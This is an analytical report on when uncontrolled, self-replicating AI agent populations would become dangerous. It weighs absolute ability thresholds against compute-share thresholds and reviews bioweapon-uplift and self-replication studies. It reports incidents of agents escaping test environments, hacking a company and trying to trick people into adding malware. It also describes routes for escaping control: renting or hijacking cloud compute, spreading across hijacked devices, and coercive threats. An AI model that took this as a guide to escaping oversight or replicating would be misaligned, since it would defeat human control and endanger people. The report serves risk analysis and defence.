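# Absolute and Relative Thresholds for the Danger of Rogue AI Populations

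## What it means for a rogue AI population to become dangerous

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run, and may multiply, outside the control of any person or organisation, together with the computers, money and other resources they command. People who study this possibility disagree about when such a population would become dangerous. Some think it becomes dangerous once its models reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to carry out AI research unaided or help someone build a mass-casualty weapon. Others think the danger depends on how the agents compare with the defenders, meaning the governments, companies and private people who oppose them and the AI those opponents use. Because the defenders also have strong AI, people who hold this view compare the two sides' computing power, wealth and skilled labour.

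Whether the threshold for danger is absolute or relative affects what officials should monitor. If AIs become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, a government can test each new model before release without knowing how many chips anyone has. If the danger depends on how the rogue population compares with its opponents, a government can learn little from those tests until someone has counted the resources on both sides.

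### Models, compute and agents

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware can support. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can pursue a task over many steps.

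Frontier models are the most capable current models. Their developers mostly keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer who misbehaves. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input.

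Compute is the processing power that trains and runs models. Chips differ a good deal, so analysts need a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a quantity of chips to this unit, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because chips' performance in use can differ from their specifications.

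For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic at that date, with wide margins of error.

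### How agents could end up outside anyone's control

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* lists several ways self-sustaining AIs might arise: they might escape during training or testing, break free from ordinary commercial use, or be released deliberately. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes a possible next step in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent contacts a cloud provider and finds a way to run there, either paying its own bill or using an unsuspecting customer's account, and the company that built it can no longer switch it off. It could then spread by hacking more machines or obtaining money such as Bitcoin.

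To spread in this way, an agent must copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision. An agent that rents access to a company's model cannot do this, because it can copy its instructions and notes but the company holds the weights. Agents with their own weights need a lot of expensive hardware to run large models, and they must outbid other users for it or steal it.

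This report counts an AI as rogue if it is outside human control, whatever its goal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) considers both AI worms that people release and agents that replicate on their own initiative. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such agents from public information, also uses control as its criterion and excludes AI that human attackers direct. A criminal's AI worm is his weapon as long as he can steer it or call it back. Once he can do neither, it belongs to a rogue population, even if it still pursues the goal he gave it.

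Some researchers dislike the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 did exactly what they had been trained to do, inside badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed negligence for the best-known case. They may well be right about the causes, but an obedient agent that nobody can stop still uses chips and can do damage. Their objection therefore matters more for preventing a rogue population than for judging how dangerous one would be.

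### Ability, size and share

Here, c is the ability of the population's models, R is the population's resources, and D is the defenders' resources, measured in the same unit as R. An asterisk marks the level at which danger begins.

| Threshold | Condition | How the population comes to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | c ≥ c* | Its models improve |
| Fixed-size | R ≥ R* | It gains chips, agents or money |
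| Relative | R/(R+D) ≥ s* | It outgrows the defenders, or they lose resources |

The relative condition rearranges to R ≥ D × s*/(1 − s*). If s* is 10%, the population must hold at least a ninth of what the defenders hold. A relative threshold therefore works like an absolute threshold that rises and falls in proportion to D.

The fixed-size threshold is absolute in form, since it does not include D, and people easily confuse it with the ability threshold. "A million rogue agents" and "agents that can design a pathogen" both sound like fixed lines, but the first is about quantity and the second is about skill. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a model in which the two thresholds differ. Agents hack computers to make room for more agents. If each agent works alone, growth depends on individual skill, not group size. If the agents collaborate, an attempt succeeds with a probability p(N)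 that rises with the number of agents N, and after a success each agent adds κ new agents on average.

Suppose, for simplicity, that defenders remove a fraction δ of the agents between attempts. The population then grows when κ × p(N) is greater than δ. With κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the success rate p(N) must be above 20%. A group too small to reach that rate shrinks, while a larger group of identical agents grows, so there is a threshold in population size even when ability is held constant.

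The example also shows that a threshold stated as a fixed group size can still depend on the defenders. If they patch their software and halve the agents' chance of success at every N, the group must now be large enough to have had a 40% chance against the old software. The critical size rises even though the agents haven't changed. Some ability thresholds also depend on the defenders. "Able to break into a well-secured bank" sounds like a property of the model, but better security at the bank takes the ability away. A threshold is absolute only if it stays the same when the defenders improve, which has to be checked case by case.

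One could combine the conditions, for instance by counting a population as dangerous only if its models pass c* and its share passes s*.

### Necessary condition, sufficient condition or early warning

A proposed threshold for danger may be a necessary condition, a sufficient condition, or an early warning. A rogue AI population below a necessary threshold is not dangerous, and one above a sufficient threshold always is. Crossing an early-warning threshold is a good reason to prepare, though the danger may come later or not at all.

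It is doubtful that a rogue AI population must be able to self-replicate to become dangerous, because people could copy the agents for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to treating self-replication as sufficient. It argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers stops working, and the system can spread, hide and keep improving until people can no longer restore oversight. However, several of those steps are only possibilities, and each could fail. For example, a population might copy itself competently and still run out of money. A weaker claim is that self-replication is an early warning sign. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, and past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also tracked it.

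A threshold can serve as a necessary condition for danger, a sufficient condition or an early warning. A single dangerous population below the threshold would show that crossing it isn't necessary for danger, and a single harmless population above it would show that crossing it isn't sufficient. Neither case would refute an early warning, which people have to judge by how often it misses danger, how often it raises a false alarm and how much time it gives them to respond.

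A single threshold can hardly mark both when to start preparing and when it is too late to prepare, because a rogue AI population may keep growing while defenders get ready. If the population quadruples every year and defenders need six months to respond, it will double in that time, so the warning threshold must be no more than half the dangerous size.

### Dangerous in what way

"Dangerous" also covers very different harms. The mildest is a persistent nuisance, in which agents steal compute, run frauds and break into systems year after year, as malware already does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars of damage, ABC News reports. But in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut puts the worldwide cost of ordinary cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year already, and he considers it largely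 manageable.

In a mass-casualty event, a great many people die, perhaps from a biological weapon or an attack on power and water systems. The survivors might still track down every agent responsible. In a lasting loss of human control, people permanently lose the ability to correct or overrule AI systems on matters that decide their future.

This last harm needs some care, because every rogue population is out of control by definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* links replication to a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, but that phrase would also describe a few thousand spam bots that nobody can fully eliminate, in which case people would have lost control of very little besides the bots. Losing control of society's direction is a far larger harm, and it does not follow from losing control of some AI systems without further argument.

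Which threshold looks plausible also depends on the kind of harm. A mass-casualty attack might need only one success by a small group, so it is at least possible that the group's skill matters most and the defenders' general superiority matters little. To take lasting control, a population would have to keep prevailing against everyone else, so the defenders' strength seems hard to ignore.

### One unchanging population in a changing world

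A hypothetical rogue population has 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and never gains or loses a chip or changes its model. It is sizeable, with about a twelfth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at that date. It holds 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then.

A rogue population that stays the same size becomes a smaller share of the total as the world's AI compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and it expected similar growth in 2026. Another tripling would bring the total to 60 million and reduce the population's share to about 0.17%. One more would reduce it to 0.06%. The defenders' models also improve. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous best.

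On the absolute view, this population is as dangerous at the end as at the beginning. If its model could help someone make a pathogen in 2025, it still can. A fixed-size threshold gives the same result, because R has not changed. On the relative view, if danger is proportional to share, it has fallen by two thirds in the first year, and the population has dropped from above a 0.3% threshold to below it without anyone attacking it.

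How far a rogue population's share falls depends on whether one measures raw compute or the capacity to run AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew only 2.6 times. If a population started with 0.5% and kept only its old chips, its share would fall to about 0.19% by the compute measure and 0.11% by the agent measure. The share depends just as much on who counts as a defender. Counting every other chip in the world as a defender's overstates their compute, since many of those chips recommend videos or serve advertisements. Against only the five leading developers, which together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, the starting share is 1.6% instead of 0.5%.

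A real population would probably try to get more chips, and it could download better open-weight models as they appeared. On the relative view, growth would make it more dangerous only if it grew faster than the world's stock of chips. If the population doubled in a year while the world's stock tripled, its share would fall by a third. If it quadrupled every year against the same tripling, its share would double in about two and a half years. The relative view also implies, awkwardly for defenders, that if they shut down half of their own data centres in a panic and the rogue agents lose nothing, the agents' share roughly doubles.

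### What had happened by December 2026

In October 2026, Sourbut distinguished four types of rogue activity: breaking in, where AI agents gain unauthorised access to other people's systems; breaking out, where they leave the environment meant to contain them; full escape; and insider infiltration. The first two had already happened, and he wrote that the others "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby."

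His running example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents came to light that summer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source software project. All the incidents reported by then happened during tests of hacking ability, and only the Hugging Face attack involved breaking out.

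Only full escape would create a rogue population as defined above, because the agents would be running on hardware from which their developer cannot remove them. No full escape was publicly known as of early December 2026, so the known value of R was zero. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, but other experts quoted by ABC News found the idea far-fetched.

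The public record is a weak guide to whether R is zero. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compiled a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* before the July attack, relying mostly on what companies choose to publish. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or did not detect.

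## Weapons ability as a fixed threshold

The best argument for an absolute threshold comes from weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. A rogue population would have to beat its opponents repeatedly to take over the world, but it might need only one successful attack to kill a great many people. That attack could succeed even if the defenders owned 99.9% of the world's chips.

### The single-success argument

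The argument has three premises:

1. Some weapons can kill a very large number of people after one successful use.
2. A small group could make and use such a weapon if it had the necessary knowledge.
3. AI models above some level of ability can supply that knowledge.

If all three are true, a small rogue population whose models have reached that level is dangerous regardless of its share of the world's resources.

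Under this argument, an attacker needs some resources, since even a small team with a laboratory costs money, but the defenders' total resources don't matter. In a long war, the richer side can lose battles, replace its losses and still win. Defenders can't recover this way from a mass-casualty attack, because the first loss is the harm they wanted to prevent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. The American government could try to ban physics research, but someone would leak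 or rediscover the secret. It could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In his optimistic version, people flee the cities and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, make civilisation's devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The vulnerability also depends on governments being unable to reliably stop small groups in advance, which he takes to be the case today.

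How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much one use destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team needed a year to make a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A threshold of ability therefore has to specify the weapon as well as the team's skill. The biological agent is hypothetical, but the first premise is most plausible for contagious disease, because each victim can infect others, while a bomb or a poison mostly harms the people near it.

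The government in the thought experiment has far more money, soldiers and scientists than any bomber but still loses, which supports the absolute view. However, Bostrom's argument also depends on the number of bombers. One person with an easily made nuclear bomb destroys one city, and civilisation falls because hundreds of people would each do the same. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

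### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to make and use a weapon succeeds with probability q, and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
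| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While P is small, it is roughly q × n, so making ten times as many attempts raises P about as much as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. The size of a population therefore matters even here. At q = 0.1%, a population with the resources for ten attempts has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one with the resources for a thousand will more likely than not cause one, even if both run the same model.

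The formula also gives the number of attempts that makes a population dangerous. If a 10% chance of catastrophe counts as dangerous, that number is 106 at q = 0.1%, 11 at q = 1%, and one at q = 10%. For weaker models, the weapons argument therefore gives a fixed-size threshold, which becomes a pure ability threshold only once a single attempt is too risky to accept.

An attempt here means a whole project, with people, premises and materials, so n is not the number of agents. A million agents that share one laboratory may make only one attempt at a time, though they may plan it better than a hundred agents would.

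The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's method contains an error that makes every attempt fail, and a 10% chance that the method is sound and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The average q is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts now give a 10% chance of success, compared with 63% if they were independent, because repeating a flawed method doesn't help. Agents that learn from their failures would do better than this, but a failed attempt may also alert the police and make the next one harder.

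### What controlled studies have found

The claim that AI can supply the knowledge is the easiest of the three premises to test. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is how much the AI raises a person's chance of completing the task.

AI models do very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Open models, which anyone can download, now beat experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert, and the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%.

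People also do much better on computer-based biology problems when they use AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of such problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background, and 47 had scientific training and programming experience. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest set. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

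Results from a physical laboratory look different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

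So few participants finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users found the models less helpful at the end than they had in the second week. Much laboratory skill is tacit, so people learn it by watching and practising, and written advice conveys it badly.

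Planning an attack falls between answering questions and laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of the 139 people in the biological part, 45 had only a search engine, 49 had a language model from the start, and 45 began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model in a second session. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

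This contradicts Zhang and colleagues less than it seems to. Most of their problem sets consisted of separate questions, whereas the steps of a plan all have to work together. Better answers to some of the questions involved may not be enough to make a flawed plan work.

AI also helps trained biologists. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report Anthropic released in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for making a virus that is difficult to make. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, and they did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. No one produced a complete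 protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

Together, the studies support the premise that AI can supply knowledge, at least for work done on a computer, but they don't show that this knowledge lets a novice make a weapon. The models in the laboratory trial are well over a year old, however, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that newer frontier models can accurately guide a user through a broadly similar procedure. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a catastrophic weapon, and that it had assumed so for earlier models as a precaution. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of two out of four, and none thought it as useful as a world-leading expert. Users who knew how to challenge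 the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

The studies also differ from the rogue case in that the participants made the decisions and the AI advised them, whereas in a rogue population the AI would decide. On written tasks, that could make the population more capable than the trials suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the trial of Mythos Preview, five runs of the model without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the PhD biologists had with its help. In laboratory work, the population would be less capable than the trials suggest, because the agents cannot do the physical work themselves.

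### Uplift depends on the baseline

A sceptic can point out that the uplift these studies measure is itself relative. Anthropic argues that researchers must compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. Gupta and colleagues likewise define material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability beyond what other public tools allow. An unchanged model therefore provides less uplift as public tools improve.

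Reflection AI's trial illustrates how much the choice of baseline matters. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the company gave ten novices access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, a rival open model, and asked them to plan how to make a dangerous virus. The trial had no internet-only group. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The mean score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. From this and other tests, Reflection AI concluded that Beam added no material biological risk beyond what open models already posed.

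That may be enough to decide whether to release Beam, but not whether a population running Beam would be dangerous. A model can add nothing to existing risk either because it is harmless or because an equally harmful model is already available. Small increases can also compound. If each new open model made a novice 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, every release might look immaterial, but after ten releases the chance of success would be 2.6 times as high.

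Supporters of an absolute threshold can reply that it doesn't have to be based on uplift. They can define it by q, the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, and a comparison with the internet is needed only to measure how much AI contributed. This reply seems right. Besides, the baseline in an uplift study is what the attacker could do without AI, which doesn't depend on how many chips the defenders own.

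Researchers can't measure q directly, because that would mean letting people carry out the attacks. Gupta and colleagues instead asked their experts to estimate it from the written plans. For biological plans made with the model's help, the lowest of the experts' average estimates was a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. If that figure is right, 27 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. But the scenarios set the threshold at 100 casualties, far below the devastation Bostrom describes, and a plan that looks promising on paper may fail in the laboratory.

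### People, materials and equipment

Knowledge is only part of what a weapon requires, and small groups that want nuclear weapons lack more than knowledge. Physicists have understood the atomic bomb for some eighty years, but the difficulty of getting fissile material still keeps most states and groups from building one. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no private group that had ever had one.

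Biological work needs fewer rare materials, but it does need skilled people. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and about 94% still failed to finish the core sequence. A rogue AI population would first have to find the laboratory and the people. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect written protocol would leave a significant gap between the instructions and the result.

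Forecasters also expect knowledge to have a limited effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI. In the formula above, multiplying a small q by five multiplies the risk by nearly five if nothing else changes. The forecasters evidently thought that other obstacles hold attackers back, or that much of the risk has other causes.

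The usual reply is that agents can pay people to do the physical work or deceive them about its purpose. But any recruit might ask questions, make mistakes or go to the police, so the population would need money and skill at managing people as well as scientific knowledge. The need for human labor may shrink, though, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites systems in which AI planned and carried out physical experiments by itself.

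This objection raises the threshold but doesn't make it relative. The population now needs both enough ability (c ≥ c*) and enough resources (R ≥ R*), and neither condition depends on the defenders' resources D. R* might be quite low. If Bostrom's team of five working for a year were enough, a population that could rent the chips to run a large model for that year could probably also pay the team's salaries.

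### Defences that lower the odds

Defenders can also lower q. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, police can investigate suspicious purchases, and doctors can spot an outbreak early. Suppose an attack that would otherwise succeed 0.1% of the time must also get past three independent checks, each of which stops 80% of attempts. Only 0.8% of attempts pass all three, so q falls to 0.0008%. The chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds then drops from 63% to 0.8%.

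Vaccines may do nothing to prevent a release, but they can reduce an epidemic's death toll from millions to thousands, so that the weapon no longer counts as catastrophic.

AI can help with this defensive work too. In an exercise described in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to use the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the two biologists who specialized in plant disease from those of the three who did not, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise produced only plans, but it suggests that AI can spread scarce expertise among defenders as well as attackers.

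Better screening or vaccines raise the level of ability that an attacker needs. This counts against calling the threshold absolute, because an absolute threshold has to stay the same when defenders improve. Bostrom accepts this point, since in his account a vulnerability opens when a destructive technology arrives and closes when people can protect themselves at a reasonable cost.

Supporters of the absolute view reply that defences may share a weakness. If whatever gets past one of the three checks gets past them all, the chance of a success in a thousand attempts is 18% instead of 0.8%. They add that defences take time to build and deploy, and that some weapons may have no defence. Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons have none, in which case an easy way to make them would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

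q depends on which defences are in place and hardly at all on the defenders' total resources. If nobody screens DNA orders, defenders with a thousand times the rogue population's compute are no safer from an attack by that route than defenders with twice as much. Doubling the number of data centres doesn't help until someone uses them to design a vaccine or detect an outbreak. Defenders with more resources can build more of every defence, and over the years they probably will. But an attacker who needs only one success can look for a defence they neglected. The weapons threshold therefore moves as defences change but, unlike a relative threshold, it doesn't move in proportion to D.

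### Whether a rogue population would have a motive

The argument so far has assumed that the agents would want to use the weapon. But a pandemic that killed enough engineers and power-station workers could shut down the agents too. Their chips need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement, and for now people provide all of these.

Bostrom's reasoning about motives also applies poorly to copies of a single AI model. He expects some people to use an easily made weapon because human motives vary so much that a large enough group will include a few people who want mass destruction. Copies of one model probably vary much less, so a million of them might include none willing to cause mass destruction, or all of them might be willing.

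One answer is that dependence on people removes only some motives for an attack. An agent may pursue a destructive goal that a person gave it before losing control of it, and it may have no goal of preserving its own hardware. It may also misjudge how far a disease will spread. Agents could also come to depend less on people if machines take over more of the work in power stations and chip factories.

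A population might also gain from the weapon without using it, by threatening to release it unless people leave its servers alone. The threat is less credible if carrying it out would destroy the population too, but the agents could threaten a smaller attack that they expect to survive. Such threats would give a small minority influence out of proportion to its resources.

Human attackers can use the same models as the agents, and they don't depend on data centres as the agents do. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. If an open-weight model gives anyone who tries a 0.1% chance of success per attempt (q), and human groups make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4.9%. Another 50 attempts by a rogue population would raise it to 9.5%. If the agents make no attempts because they need the power grid,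 the chance stays at 4.9%, all of it from human groups.

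## Self-replication and autonomous research as fixed thresholds

Some proposed absolute thresholds involve abilities that harm nobody by themselves, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to another computer or design a better version of itself. The worry is that a population with either ability could keep growing, in numbers or in skill, until it became dangerous in some other way, in which case its starting size would hardly matter.

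### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They count an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more compute
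- install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

The threshold deliberately excludes an AI's ability to steal its own weights from its developer, so that the threshold would still be useful after someone had leaked the weights and the AI no longer needed to escape.

The threshold was meant to bound risk. While people control how many copies of a model run and for how long, they can test it and estimate the worst it could do. Once it can replicate unaided, they have to consider what millions of copies might do over several years. The copies might train better successors, teach themselves to design biological weapons, or commit simple crimes such as blackmail on an enormous scale. Kinniment and colleagues therefore treat ARA as the point at which the risk becomes much harder to bound, which is a weaker claim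 than that danger begins there.

The AIs of 2023 were far from this point. The researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks that they thought were all easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to trick a consenting student into revealing a password, researched a different person with the same name. Failing such tasks is good evidence that an agent lacks ARA, but an agent could pass them all and still lack it. Black, Stickland and colleagues later ran a larger set of tests called RepliBench. They found that five frontier models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of its components.

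An agent's capacity for ARA depends partly on the defenses it faces, just as the ability to break into a bank depends partly on the bank's security. An agent loses that capacity if better fraud detection cuts off its income or if no provider will rent it compute.

### A threat or a benchmark?

In 2024 AI safety researchers argued on an online forum about whether ARA was a threat in its own right. One participant thought that a population that could replicate, and adapt well enough to hide, would be past the point of no return. If a chip rents for $1 an hour, an agent running on it that reliably earns more than that can save up and rent another. People could never be sure they had deleted the last copy, and a single survivor could start the spread again. Natural selection would then favour the copies that were best at resisting shutdown. The participant put the chance of a gradual, irreversible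 loss of control at 60%.

A critic replied that such agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading detection. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI laboratories with far less compute, and they would attract more police attention as they grew. The critic was much more worried about the millions of other AIs that people would be giving sensitive work inside companies and governments. On this view, researchers chose ARA as a benchmark because it is concrete, easy to measure and roughly correlated with more dangerous abilities, and others then mistook it for the threat itself.

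Another participant defended ARA as a reasonable way to bound danger, because an AI that cannot keep itself running on a rented server is unlikely to defeat a government. The critic agreed that ruling out ARA rules out most of the danger, but thought this was because ARA is such a low bar. A decent software engineer could probably do what it requires, whereas the more plausible catastrophes involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level. If so, ARA is nearly necessary for danger, at least when no human is helping the agents, but far from sufficient.

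A fourth participant argued that rogue agents of roughly human ability could be very hard to eliminate, as insurgencies and hacker networks have been, but that the world could probably keep them away from most of its AI chips. This seems the most plausible of the four positions, and it separates two properties that the point-of-no-return argument conflates, since a population can be permanent without being powerful.

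### Small models on cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman (2026), examines whether AI could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. These devices can run only small models. The study focuses on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, while some frontier models may have more than five trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

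A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware in the study. The researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The split model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

The most important test covered the whole chain, from finding a new machine to setting up a working model there and continuing the spread. In a closed network of eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four out of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the chain. The small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical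 rate. They think a replicator built on such models would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the study's acknowledged limits. The simulated devices required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound on the real-world rate. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The forecast for small models is a rough estimate.

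Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections.

It makes little difference that the agents were following instructions, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it the same instructions. The missing login isn't decisive, since criminals have already captured millions of badly secured devices without AI. The separate server matters much more. GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on each device and never copied itself, so no model in the test replicated itself from start to finish. Kurtzer is right that the study did not demonstrate self-replication. Whether small models can soon do it depends on a trend continuing.

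Suppose models can replicate themselves across hijacked devices. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a calculation from the study based on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that exceeded two million at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of a model, two million would run about 133,000 copies. The article puts their combined output at about that of 40 H100 chips. This may be too high, because the estimate is based on 80,000 tokens per second, and 133,000 copies producing 0.39 tokens per second each would produce only 52,000, which is the output of 26 H100s on the same assumptions. Using the higher figure, the whole population would have about one thirty-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025.

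A population that starts on 15 devices and doubles every three days would reach almost two million devices after 17 doublings, or about seven weeks. This assumes that nobody removes any copies and that vulnerable devices don't run out.

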